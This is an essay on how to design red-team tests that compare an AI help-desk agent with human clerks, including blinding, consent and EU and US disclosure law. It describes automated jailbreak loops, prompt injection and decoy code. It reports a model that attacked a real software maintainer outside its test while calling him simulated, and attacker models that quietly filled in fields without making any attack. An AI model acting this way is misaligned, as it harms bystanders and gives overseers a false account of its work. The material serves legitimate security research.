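It is simplest to ask red teamers at the end whether they think they attacked an AI system or a human, but by then they know how their attacks turned out. Patients in a drug trial who get better may guess for that reason alone that they had the real drug. Similarly, red teamers who expect AI agents to be easy targets may guess that they faced one because their attacks succeeded.

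Suppose none of the attackers knows what they are facing during the attack. Against the agent, 16 of 40 get the address, and all 16 conclude from their success that it was an AI. The other 24 split evenly between the two answers. That makes 28 guesses of AI and 12 of human, an index of 0.40, even though nobody knew while attacking. Among those who guessed AI, 57% had succeeded, compared with none of those who guessed human. An analyst might conclude that recognising the agent helped attackers to beat it, but the successful attackers guessed AI only because they had already beaten it.

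The guesses about the clerk would not fully correct this. If 8 of 40 attackers succeed against the clerk and wrongly conclude they faced an AI, and the rest again split evenly, the index for the clerk is −0.20. The sum is then 0.20, the same as in the table above, but here it comes entirely from the difference in success rates.

Asking before anyone has succeeded, for example after the fifth message, avoids the problem. But the question can change the attack. A red teamer who had never wondered whether the target was an AI or a human will start to wonder once asked, much as the warned attackers in the Tularosa study went looking for deception. The company could ask a randomly chosen quarter of its red teamers early on and the rest only at the end. If the early group attacks differently, the question was probably the cause.

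Asking attackers to explain their guess also helps. An attacker who says "It replied in two seconds" has noticed a clue that the company can remove before the next round, while one who says "It did what my hidden instruction told it to" found out what they were facing because the attack worked.

The company can also check the transcripts, which doesn't interrupt anyone. It can record when each red teamer first tries a trick that could work only on a machine, and when they stop trying such tricks. If attackers facing the clerk give up on prompt injection after two messages while attackers facing the agent keep using it, both groups are acting on a correct guess, even if they write something else on the form later.

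## Does the answer change when the attacker is an AI?

Asking red teamers early on what they think they are attacking can change how they attack. If the red teamer is a language model, the company can avoid this by copying the session partway through, asking the question in one copy and letting the attack continue in the other. It can also start the same attacker from scratch thousands of times, telling it in some runs that the target is an AI and in others that the target is a human. But AI attackers may refuse to attack, which hired professionals rarely do.

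### How automated red teaming works

In automated red teaming, a model writes an attack, a program sends it to the target, and a judge, often another model, decides whether the attack succeeded. If it fails, a model analyzes why and revises it. The cycle repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. An attacker can also adjust within a single conversation. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios*, the attacking model's instructions gave it a false identity and a plan, and it could switch from urgency to emotional pressure after a refusal.

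An attacker like this has only its training, its instructions and the target's replies to go on. In a fresh session it has no memory of earlier chats and no colleagues to share information with, so the company can control the information it has about the target much more tightly than with a person. For an AI target, the company can therefore measure Y(AI, "AI") and Y(AI, "human") easily and precisely. The clerk's success rates remain harder to measure, because a clerk can answer only so many chats a day.

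The design of the loop can also favour one side of the comparison. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested who should diagnose a failed attack. When the target model explained the failure in its own session and a separate session wrote the next attack, 63.2% of attacks eventually succeeded, compared with 57.3% when separate sessions did both jobs. Much of the benefit came from the target's record of its own reasoning, since removing it lowered success by 6 to 17 points. This is a good way to find weaknesses in an AI agent, but it would spoil a comparison with a human clerk, who would notice the test if stopped and asked to explain every refusal.

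### What changes when only the instructions change

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Instructions for people usually began with the goal and often listed forbidden actions, while those for AI attackers usually began by assigning a role and often told the model to ignore ethical constraints. Human and AI attackers in nominally the same exercise may therefore receive quite different instructions.

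Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took five real sets of instructions written for human red teamers and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and a standard program refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. About 20,800 produced usable responses.

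| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with definitions of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The effect of more specific instructions depended on the type of harm. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell and then rose, which accounts for the partial recovery in the first row. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, success at eliciting physical harm dropped from 13.9% to about 5% once the instructions named something narrower, apparently because the more explicit attacks triggered refusals.

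The evidence for the other three features is weaker. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so the comparison is effectively between a few organisations' ways of writing instructions, which also differ in other respects. The result for length is also unstable, since long instructions did best in the raw figures but short ones did best after statistical adjustment. The p-values may also be too small, because the analysis did not account for similarities among attacks from the same version, of which there were 45. However, the main patterns reappeared when a stronger model did the attacking.

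Every target in the experiment was an AI model, so it provides no direct evidence about blinding. It does show how easily a company could confuse the effect of the label with the effect of the surrounding text. If the instructions for attacking the AI agent include sample jailbreaks and those for attacking the clerk include no examples, the examples could explain any difference in success. The two sets of instructions should differ only in what they say about the target.

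### A warning about decoys

An experiment with coding agents comes closer to varying what the attacker is told about its target. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RedHerring, which protects software by adding decoys. These are stretches of code that look like security flaws but sit behind a condition that no input can satisfy. Without the defender's secret key, proving that the condition is impossible requires solving a hard mathematical problem.

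An AI agent takes about eleven times as long to check a suspected vulnerability as to spot it, so checking decoys leaves less time for real ones. Zhang and colleagues gave agents up to three hours on each of 70 codebases, with and without five decoys. The decoys reduced the number of real vulnerabilities the agents confirmed by 38.7% to 60.4%, depending on the model.

They then told one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, that the codebase might contain decoys. They tested it with and without this warning, on code with and without decoys, which are the same four combinations as in the Tularosa study. The warned agent spent about 30% of its output on decoys, compared with about half without the warning. Even so, it confirmed 37.2% fewer vulnerabilities in code with decoys than in code without them. The warning also led the agent to find fewer vulnerabilities in code that had no decoys, as a false warning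 may have done to Tularosa's human hackers.

Decoys reduced the number of flaws this model found by 60.4% without a warning and by 37.2% with one. The difference overstates how much the warning helped, because the warned agent also found fewer flaws in clean code. Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and tested the warning on only one model, so the size of its effect is uncertain. But it is plausible that a warning would reduce finds in clean code, since an agent that distrusts everything will give up on some real flaws.

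Suspecting a decoy did not always save the agent effort, either. In one run without a warning, the agent described a decoy as a possible red herring but kept returning to it and submitted five failed attacks.

### How models treat humans and other AIs

Models change how they play when only the opponent's label changes. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on the beauty contest, a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Each model played 50 times against each of three opponents, labelled "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you". The label clearly affected 21 of the models, whose typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, made no distinction or an inconsistent one.

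Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but the models may simply have learned from accounts of the game that people guess around 20 and perfect reasoners guess zero. Either way, the label changed the models' guesses by about 20 points, while the students who played against both people and chatbots changed their average guess by only 6. The two experiments used different rules and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but an AI attacker might react more strongly than a person would to the words "your target is an AI".

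A label can also change how kindly a model behaves. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini divide points between a member of their own group and a member of another. The agents chose among 13 numbered splits, where 7 was even and lower numbers favoured their own group. In one version of the task, they averaged 4.2 when the other group also consisted of agents, and 6.7 when they were told it consisted of humans. When Wang and colleagues planted notes in the agents' memories suggesting that no live human was taking part, the average fell to 3.1, although the task still described the other group as human.

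The model was old and small, and it was handing out points, so the figures don't transfer to attacks. The result suggests that a label works only if the model accepts it. Red-teaming tests often look artificial, and an attacker that concludes "the clerk is part of the exercise" may treat the clerk as it would a machine. A label can also make a model kinder to another AI. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that models could become more cooperative when they saw signals that a counterpart made decisions similarly, though models differed enormously. An attacker told that the help desk runs on a model like itself might go easy on it.

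What a model says about its target may not match how it acts. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test, while stating that the maintainer was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulator and added up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and off limits. With more evidence, the model said more often that attacking would harm a real person when it was questioned in a separate copy of the session. But in the copies where it continued the task, it attacked just as often.

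Some of the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were poor. It treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. An attacker could easily make the same mistake about a clerk who pastes in prepared replies. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, though it may have recognised the test. This makes questioning a copy of the attacker less useful to the help-desk company. Doing so doesn't disturb the attack, but the copy's answer may not reveal what the attack is based on.

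### Refusals that look like robustness

A model may agree to test a machine but refuse to deceive a person. In *ScamAgents* (2025), three models refused between 84% and 100% of direct requests to carry out scam calls. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models made 400 authorised attempts to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, and any model that refused went ahead after one reminder that the work was authorised.

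These results can't show that the human target caused the refusals, because the models and tasks also differed and only the computer test included a claim of authorisation. A search found no experiment that gave the same attacking model the same task and varied only whether the target was an AI or a human. But if attackers refuse more often when told they face a person, a test that discloses the target will make people look more robust than they are.

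Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI attacker gets the address in 20% of the chats where it tries, whether the target is an AI agent or a human clerk. It attacks the agent in all 200 chats and succeeds in 40. When it is told that the other target is a human clerk, it refuses to attack in 120 of 200 chats and succeeds in 16 of the remaining 80. If the company counts refusals as failed attacks, the success rate is 20% against the agent but only 8% against the clerk, so the clerk seems much harder to fool even though the two are equally easy to fool.

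If the attacker refuses at random, leaving out the refused chats gives 16 out of 80, the correct 20%. But the attacker might refuse the cruellest stories, which may also be the most effective. If the refused stories would have worked 25% of the time and the others work 12.5% of the time, the company would see 10 successes in 80 chats and still overrate the clerk.

Some refusals are also hard to spot. Most of the models tried as attackers for *ATTCK-R* (2026) refused, and one sometimes filled in every required field without including a real attack, so long conversations passed with no attempt. When Kang and colleagues asked the target's session to write the next attack on itself, the overall share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, and success fell from 63.2% to 46.2%. In one set-up the model refused only 3.6% of tasks, but success with direct requests still dropped from 85.5%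 to 60.6% because the attacks it wrote were weaker.

The company therefore needs to check whether the attacker made a genuine attempt in each chat, as well as whether the address leaked. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) did this for persuasion, using a separate model to judge whether each message tried to persuade, regardless of its effect. It found many models willing to argue to simulated people for conspiracy theories and even violence, so the company can't assume that every model will hold back against a human target.

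Models also refuse to attack targets that aren't people. Zhang and colleagues left Claude and GPT models out of the decoy experiment because they refused to hunt for vulnerabilities. Feffer and colleagues had to turn off their main attacker's reasoning because it led to refusals, even though all its targets were AIs. An attacker that is willing to tell a clerk a sad story but refuses to write a prompt injection would make the AI agent look too robust instead.

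Better instructions may not solve this. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused security defenders more often when the defenders said they were authorised, perhaps because such claims resemble a common way of tricking models. If the attacker is not told whether the target is a human or an AI, the label cannot cause unequal refusals, but the attacker may still refuse once the replies begin to sound human.

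### Can AI attackers stand in for human ones?

AI attackers are often more successful than people. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches to a set of AI-hacking challenges succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Participants chose their own methods, and only 3% to 5% used automation, so those who did may also have been more skilled. Nasr and colleagues warn against simple comparisons between human and automated attackers, because human contestants range from experts to beginners and an automated attacker may make orders of magnitude more attempts.

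A clerk may also respond differently to an AI attacker than to a human one. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a seven-day study in which people chatted with a human partner and with an AI posing as a human, and trusted the AI more. An AI attacker's success against clerks could therefore overstate what a human thief would achieve.

In deciding whether to blind red teamers, the attackers' overall success matters less than whether AI and human attackers react alike to information about the target. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed, but several models cooperated by default in both conditions. If a model misses such a large human reaction to a change of partner, we can't trust it to predict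 how people react to the label "AI". Feffer and colleagues likewise say that their simulations should motivate studies of human red teamers, not replace them.

However, AI attackers can represent thieves who use AI. Such a thief would choose a model that doesn't refuse, or keep trying models until one complies, so a company that tests with a model that often refuses would underestimate the threat to its clerks. And if the thief tells the model to attack whoever answers, then in a realistic test the company wouldn't tell its attacking model whether the target is a human or an AI.

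## What must red teamers and human targets be told?

A company can hide the target's identity from an attacker that is a language model without asking anyone's permission. If the attacker is a person, the company needs their consent first, and it also has duties to the clerk.

### Withholding and lying

In a blinded test, a company only has to withhold a fact from red teamers. It can tell them "you may be talking to an AI or a person, and we'll tell you which afterwards." A full crossed design requires the company to lie, for example by saying "this is a clerk" when an AI agent is answering, because some attackers have to believe the wrong thing, like the players whom Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told that a bot was human.

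Saying nothing is a borderline case of deception. If a company knows its red teamers will assume they are attacking a chatbot, it is relying on a false belief whenever a human clerk answers.

Clinical trials have a standard way to withhold a fact honestly. Before joining a placebo-controlled trial, people read that they may get the drug or the placebo, how likely each is, and that they won't know which they are taking. They agree to this, so they aren't deceived. They usually find out which they took only when the whole trial is over. Red teamers can agree to the same terms, and they should also have to wait until everyone has finished, because someone who learns that the first target was an AI may recognise its style in a later session.

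Lying needs a stronger justification. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the expected value of the study justifies it and no honest method is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. It also requires researchers to explain any deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. American federal rules exempt some low-risk behavioural studies from most requirements even if they use deception, provided participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them about the study's nature or purpose. A company testing its own security is often outside these rules, but a university partner would probably bring in an ethics board.

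Letting people withdraw their data can distort the comparison. Suppose 8 of 40 attackers get the address from the clerk, and 4 of those 8 withdraw out of shame when they learn that they deceived a person. The success rate falls from 20% to 11% (4 of 36). Attackers who fooled the AI agent have less reason to withdraw, so the comparison would overstate the clerk's robustness.

Lies can also spoil later tests, since a company may well hire the same red teamers again. Experimental economists generally refuse to deceive participants, partly because people who have been fooled once may stop believing instructions. The Tularosa participant who still distrusted real machines a day after a false warning shows how this could happen with professionals.

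### Clerks who don't know about the test

Testers such as Herzog prefer a target who does not expect the attack, because a real thief gives no warning. But a target who doesn't know about the test hasn't agreed to it.

The nearest precedent is the fake phishing email that many employers send their staff. In an experiment published in 2007, researchers at Indiana University sent similar emails to students. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% of students gave away their university password, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger. The university's ethics board had allowed this without the students' consent, because asking for it would have put them on guard. Some students were furious when they found out, and a few wanted the researchers fired.

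The web company GoDaddy caused similar anger in December 2020 when it emailed its staff about a $650 holiday bonus, then told about 500 people who responded that they had failed a phishing test. It later apologised. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises employers not to punish people who fall for phishing, because staff who fear punishment are slower to report real mistakes.

A help-desk test could upset employees more than a phishing test, because a clerk may spend half an hour comforting a customer who turns out to be an actor, while clicking a link takes a second. A phishing test also usually covers hundreds of people, but the human baseline may come from three or four clerks, so their colleagues can easily work out who gave away the address. The company should therefore keep names out of the results and promise not to discipline anyone because of them.

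It should also say what the test is for. The result may help decide whether an AI agent replaces the clerks, and someone asked to take part would want to know that. Unfortunately, telling the clerks gives them a reason to refuse every unusual request during the test.

### Clerks who are waiting for an attack

The company could instead ask clerks to volunteer, or hire people to play clerks, and tell them to expect attacks. This solves the problem of consent but makes the targets more alert than clerks normally are.

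Suppose the customer can't remember their last order in half of all attacks and 2% of honest chats. If one chat in a thousand is an attack, as might be true on an ordinary day, a chat with this warning sign has only a 2.4% chance of being an attack, and a sensible clerk will usually go on helping. If half the chats in the test are attacks, the chance is 96%, and a sensible clerk will refuse. Even if only one chat in twenty is an attack, the chance is 57%.

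A human target's alertness could change the comparison substantially. In the earlier worked example, informed attackers succeeded 95% of the time against the AI agent and 80% against the clerk, who gave in to 15% of attempts at persuasion. If an alert clerk gives in to half as many, the success rate against the clerk falls to 54%. The gap between the targets grows from 15 percentage points to 41, although the agent and the attacks are the same.

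A broad warning does less damage. The company can tell all its clerks that it will test the help desk sometime in the next three months, let them opt out, and mix a few attacks into their ordinary work. This is weaker consent than agreeing to a particular session, but far better than none. If the test needs a separate session, actors playing honest customers can keep the share of attacks low. In either case, the company should count how many honest customers each clerk turns away, because a clerk can block every attack by refusing everyone.

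### Things people say only to machines

A red teamer who thinks a machine is answering may threaten it, insult it or invent a graphic story about abuse. If a clerk is answering, the clerk has to read all of this, and the red teamer later learns that they said it to a person.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe how red teaming can harm the people who do it, even when the target is only a model. Red teamers may have to think like a harasser or a trafficker, and acting against their own moral code can cause a form of distress called moral injury. The researchers compare this with the "loss of self" sometimes seen in undercover police officers. They also say there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of AI red teaming, so nobody knows how common such harm is.

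Testers of AI models know that they aren't hurting the target, but red teamers in a blinded test can't be sure of that. They may feel guilty only later, when they learn that they attacked a person. The experiments on guilt by Karpus and colleagues can't show how people feel when they learn that a supposed machine was a person, because all the participants knew which they faced.

The simplest protection is a rule that red teamers must write every message as if a person will read it, with no threats, slurs or sexual content. The rule protects the clerk too, but it may make the AI agent look safer than it is, because a thief who knows an AI is answering can write anything. If the company is worried about attacks that break the rule, it can try them on the agent alone in an open test.

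Gillespie and colleagues list other measures organisers can take, including warnings, breaks and the right to opt out. They note that employees may not feel able to refuse a red-teaming request from their own company, and that unused counselling doesn't prove nobody needed it.

Before assigning targets, the company should ask red teamers whether they are willing to deceive a person, and anyone unwilling should sit out the whole test. If red teamers could instead drop out on learning that they had been assigned the clerk, the clerk would face only the attackers least troubled by lying to people, which would distort the comparison between the two targets. Red teamers should still be free to stop later, but the company needs to report how many did so against each target.

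### The EU's disclosure rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A company that builds a chatbot for its own help desk counts as a provider. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, but they did not postpone this duty. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the extra time applies only to Article 50(2), which covers labelling AI-generated content.

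The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how to comply. A provider must tell people that they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of their first interaction, and the system must also disclose this whenever someone asks. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

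Article 50(1) has two exceptions, and neither fits a blinded test well. One covers systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime. The other applies when it is obvious that an AI is answering. The European Commission limits this second exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and lists help-desk chatbots among the systems that don't qualify. Professional red teamers are harder to mislead than ordinary customers, but a blinded test works only if they doubt whether an AI or a human is answering.

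The company's best argument is that Article 50 does not apply to the test. The Act excludes testing before a system goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The help-desk company is still deciding whether to use its agent. If it built the agent itself and tests it in a separate chat window with invented customers, the exclusion probably applies. It probably would not cover a test in the live queue. It is less clear whether it covers an agent bought from a supplier, since that agent may already be on the market.

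Systems developed and put into service only for scientific research are also excluded. In the European Commission's example, researchers studying whether people can tell a talking AI from a human don't have to disclose the AI. That is close to a blinded test, but under the Commission's guidelines the duty applies if the same system is also put into service for another purpose. The guidelines don't make clear whether researchers could then still leave out the disclosure in their own sessions. A company choosing between an agent and a clerk may also struggle to call its test scientific research.

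If the agent is already answering customers and no exclusion applies, red teamers' consent to a blinded test probably does not by itself satisfy the wording of Article 50(1). They know that an AI may answer, so they are not being tricked, and the main purpose of the rule is arguably satisfied. But they have not been told that they are facing an AI now, and the agent would have to admit it when asked. This inference is unsettled, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The safest course is to finish any blinded testing before launch.

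The guidelines do not require disclosure when a person relays the AI's replies, provided that person properly reviews them and sends them as the main party to the conversation. But they warn companies against using the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure. With proper review, the test would also no longer measure the agent alone.

### American state laws

American rules differ by state, and most restrict blinded tests less. For Maine and Utah, the table draws on *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, an overview by the law firm Wiley. A summary by DLA Piper (2026) covers California's older law, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text of California's new law.

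| Law | When a company must disclose that a chatbot is an AI |
|---|---|
| Maine, since September 2025 | When a reasonable consumer could think a person is answering |
| Utah, as amended in May 2025 | When a consumer clearly asks; without being asked in some higher-risk services, such as health or legal advice |
| California's older bot law | When it intends to mislead someone about the bot's identity to encourage a transaction |
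| California AB 1609, signed in September 2026 | When a reasonable person is likely to be misled into thinking a human is answering |

AB 1609 applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and should take effect on 1 January 2027. It also forbids them from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

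Advance consent plausibly satisfies most of these laws. A red teamer who has read that an AI may answer is unlikely to be misled into assuming that a human will. Someone paid to attack a help desk is also hardly an ordinary consumer, and nobody running the test is trying to sell them anything. AB 1609 also exempts chat lines that only employees or other businesses use, which may cover a private test window for a hired security firm. We know of no court ruling that confirms any of this.

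Lying is riskier, because an agent that claims to be human could break the new California law unless the exemption applies. A clerk who claims to be an AI breaks none of the rules above, because they all concern AI systems. A company can avoid both lies by having each target answer "I can't tell you that during this test". That answer would probably be acceptable under the state laws, but not in Europe if Article 50(1) applies.

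Other state laws cover companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Some require disclosure whether or not anyone would be misled, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but many exempt bots used only for customer service, according to Wiley's overview. State laws may also change. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025.

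Disclosure laws also affect whether a real thief knows they are dealing with an AI. A blinded test seemed more realistic for a company whose AI agents and human clerks answer under the same name. But in the EU, such a company must now tell everyone who reaches the agent, including thieves, that it is an AI. In Utah, it may have to say so only if asked.

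## When should attackers be blinded, and how?

What a company should tell its red teamers depends on both what real thieves know and what the company will do with the result. CSET calls the threat model the core design feature of a red-teaming exercise because it influences every other choice, and what attackers know about their target is one of those choices.

| What the company wants to know | What attackers should hear |
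|---|---|
| How the agent fails, so that engineers can fix it | The truth, plus the model's name and its defences |
| How often informed thieves would succeed | The truth |
| Whether the agent or the clerks resist the same attackers better | That it may be either, with an even chance |
| How well a service that mixes the two under one name resists attack | The real chance of reaching each |
| How much knowing the target changes the attacks | The truth for some attackers, only the odds for others |

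Whether to blind attackers is easiest to decide when the goal is to find flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this goal from their criticism of attack success rates, because a single transcript in which the agent gives away an address proves that the agent can do so. Hiding the target from the attackers would only slow them down.

### Uneven effort and wasted attempts

An open test suits a company that will replace its clerks with a labelled agent. The main objection, raised earlier, is that red teamers may go easier on one target than a thief would. Besides fixing the number of chats against each target, the company can pay the same bonus for an address from either and have someone rate the attackers' effort from their messages without seeing the replies. The ratings will show if many attackers never asked the clerk for the address, but not why. An attacker may have held back out of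 guilt or because they correctly judged that the clerk was suspicious.

The main objection to a blinded test is that attackers waste attempts on the wrong target. In the earlier example, this widened the gap from 15 to 25 points.

The best reply is to report how often persuasion and machine tricks each succeed against each target. Readers can then estimate the result for a thief who uses any mix of the two. Separate figures also matter because an agent may resist one kind of attack and not the other, as *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* suggested. The breakdown is only approximate when an attacker combines the two in one attack, for example by winning the agent's trust before sending a hidden instruction.

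If real thieves will know whether they face an AI or a human, and the company can afford only one test, it should tell the red teamers too. Blinding will waste attempts if the best attacks on the two targets differ. Red teamers who know the target might try harder against one than the other, but pay and rules can reduce that risk. Blinding is better if real thieves can't tell who is answering, and reasonable if the threat model allows only persuasion.

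### Blinding with stated odds

In the simplest blinded test, a computer randomly assigns each attacker to the agent or the clerks with equal probability. Attackers know the odds but not which target they were assigned. Telling them the odds keeps them from assuming different ones. The test then estimates the gap between the targets for attackers who think they are equally likely to face either one.

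If an AI answers nine in ten of a service's chats, the company should tell attackers those odds and assign them accordingly. This works well for estimating how often the whole service leaks an address. Comparing the AI with the clerks this way takes more attackers, because few of them reach a clerk. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) gives a formula for a related comparison in medical trials. The number of participants needed is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share in one group. A nine-to-one split therefore takes about 2.8 times as many attackers as an even split.

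If each attacker has two sessions, the computer should randomly choose the target for each session independently. An attacker who knows that one session is with the agent and the other is with a clerk can identify both by recognising either one.

### Telling half the attackers the truth

To measure how knowing the target affects the attacks without lying to anyone, the company can tell a random half of the attackers whether they face the agent or a clerk, and tell the other half only the odds of each. This makes four groups: informed and uninformed attackers against the agent, and the same against the clerks. Comparing the groups shows the gap between the agent and the clerks when attackers know their target (the open gap) and when they don't (the blinded gap). It also shows how telling attackers changes the results against each target.

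This design can't show what would happen if attackers believed something false, such as that a clerk was an AI. Completely separating the effect of the label from the effect of the target takes a crossed design with false labels, which psychologists first used to study alcohol. *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (Miller, 1995) describes a 1973 experiment in which Marlatt, Demming and Reid tested whether alcoholics lose control because of alcohol itself or because they believe they are drinking it. The researchers told half of the participants that their drinks contained alcohol and the other half that they did not. In each half, some got alcohol and some didn't. Participants thought they were comparing the taste of three drinks, but the researchers were measuring how much they drank.

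How much people drank depended on what they believed was in the glass, not on what was actually in it. This held for both alcoholics and social drinkers, though the difference was greater for alcoholics. Later studies using the same method, now called the balanced placebo design, found that alcohol itself was mostly responsible for poor performance on motor and memory tasks. Belief and reality can therefore affect different outcomes. At the help desk, the label attackers are given might mainly affect how hard they try, while the true target might mainly affect whether they succeed. A crossed test should therefore measure effort as well as success.

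*A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice* explains which groups to compare in a drug trial of this kind. For the help desk, the equivalent comparisons are:

- effect of the target = Y(AI, "human") − Y(human, "human")
- effect of the label = Y(human, "AI") − Y(human, "human")

The fourth group, Y(AI, "AI"), lets the company test whether the label has a larger effect against one target than the other. None of these groups is blinded, but the company can add two that are. *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation* reports a trial of hydroxyzine that included both kinds of group. One group took the drug twice, once labelled as the drug and once as a placebo. A second took a placebo twice under the same two labels, and a third took both without knowing which was which. Together, they covered all six combinations of what people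 took (drug or placebo) and what they were told it was (drug, placebo or undisclosed).

The crossed design has two serious drawbacks. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out that two of the four original groups hear a lie, which raises the consent problems already described. Participants may also not believe what they are told. Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel (2011), in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, note that sceptical participants, especially medical students, may wonder why the researchers are telling them what they took. Red teamers deceive people for a living, so they would probably be at least as suspicious. A clerk labelled "AI" could reveal the lie by joking about the weather.

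Enck and colleagues describe a partial solution called authorised deception, in which participants agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them. In one pain experiment, this agreement didn't spoil the data. But a company choosing between an agent and its clerks has little use for false labels, because it doesn't plan to tell thieves that its clerks are machines. False labels are more useful to researchers and to anyone whose attackers are language models.

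### A staged test

A staged test collects blinded and open results from the same people. Each attacker gets ten chats to obtain a customer's address, knowing only the odds that the target is an AI, and then writes down a guess about whether it is an AI or a human. The organisers reveal the answer, and the attacker gets ten more chats with the same kind of target.

The second stage needs a different customer, because attackers who already have the first customer's address would have nothing left to do and only those who failed would continue. It also needs a new budget of attempts, because adding informed attempts to blinded ones can only raise the share of attackers who have succeeded.

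Because the same attackers take part in both stages, differences in skill between groups matter less. But by the second stage, the attackers have also learned how the chat window works and what the identity check involves. Suppose 62% of them get an address from the clerks in the first stage and 80% in the second, after being told the truth. Some of that 18-point gain may come from practice, which the company can estimate with a comparison group that is told nothing between the stages. If that group improves from 62% to 73%, practice probably accounts for 11 of the 18 points and telling attackers the truth for only 7.

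Crossover trials, in which each patient takes two treatments in turn, usually control for the order of treatments by reversing it for half of the patients. A staged test can't reverse the order, because once attackers know what they are facing, they can't forget it. It therefore needs the comparison group, which the company should pick at random.

Learning can also distort the measured difference between the clerks and the agent, because only the clerks will be warier in the second stage. Bringing in new clerks for that stage removes most of this added wariness. The company should also not announce that it will reveal the target halfway through, since attackers might save their best stories until then. It can truthfully say that the session has two parts and that attackers may receive more information later.

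The guesses provide a rough check. Attackers who had already guessed correctly with high confidence should gain little from being told the truth, so if they improve as much as everyone else, practice is the likely reason. This is only suggestive, because good guessers may also learn quickly.

With a comparison group, the first stage of a staged test can be used to estimate the blinded gap, and the second to estimate the effect of telling practised attackers whether they face an AI or a human. That effect is probably smaller than it would be for newcomers, because the first ten chats would already have removed some of the attackers' uncertainty.

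### One comparison from start to finish

A medical experiment by Google offers the closest model for a blinded help-desk test. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared 20 primary care doctors with AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Twenty actors played 159 patients, and each patient had one text consultation with a doctor and one with AMIE, in random order. The actors didn't know which was which. The researchers instructed them to finish within 20 minutes, and instructed AMIE and the doctors not to reveal whether they were human. Specialist doctors later rated both consultations without knowing which was which.

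Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, but there are two reasons for caution. AMIE's replies were much longer and more structured than the doctors', so both the actors and the specialists could have recognized it. The doctors were also new to live text consultations and had only two practice sessions, unlike help-desk clerks, who type to customers every day. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a later study of AMIE, extended the method to three visits per patient, again by text, and says that hiding the source would be significantly harder with audio or video.

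Suppose the help-desk company wants a blinded comparison of its agent and its clerks. Before anyone attacks, it writes down that an attack succeeds if both the house number and street of an invented customer reach the attacker by any route, including an email the agent sends, within ten chats of up to 15 minutes each. The company also fixes the number of attackers and the main calculation, so that nobody can change either later to get a more flattering result.

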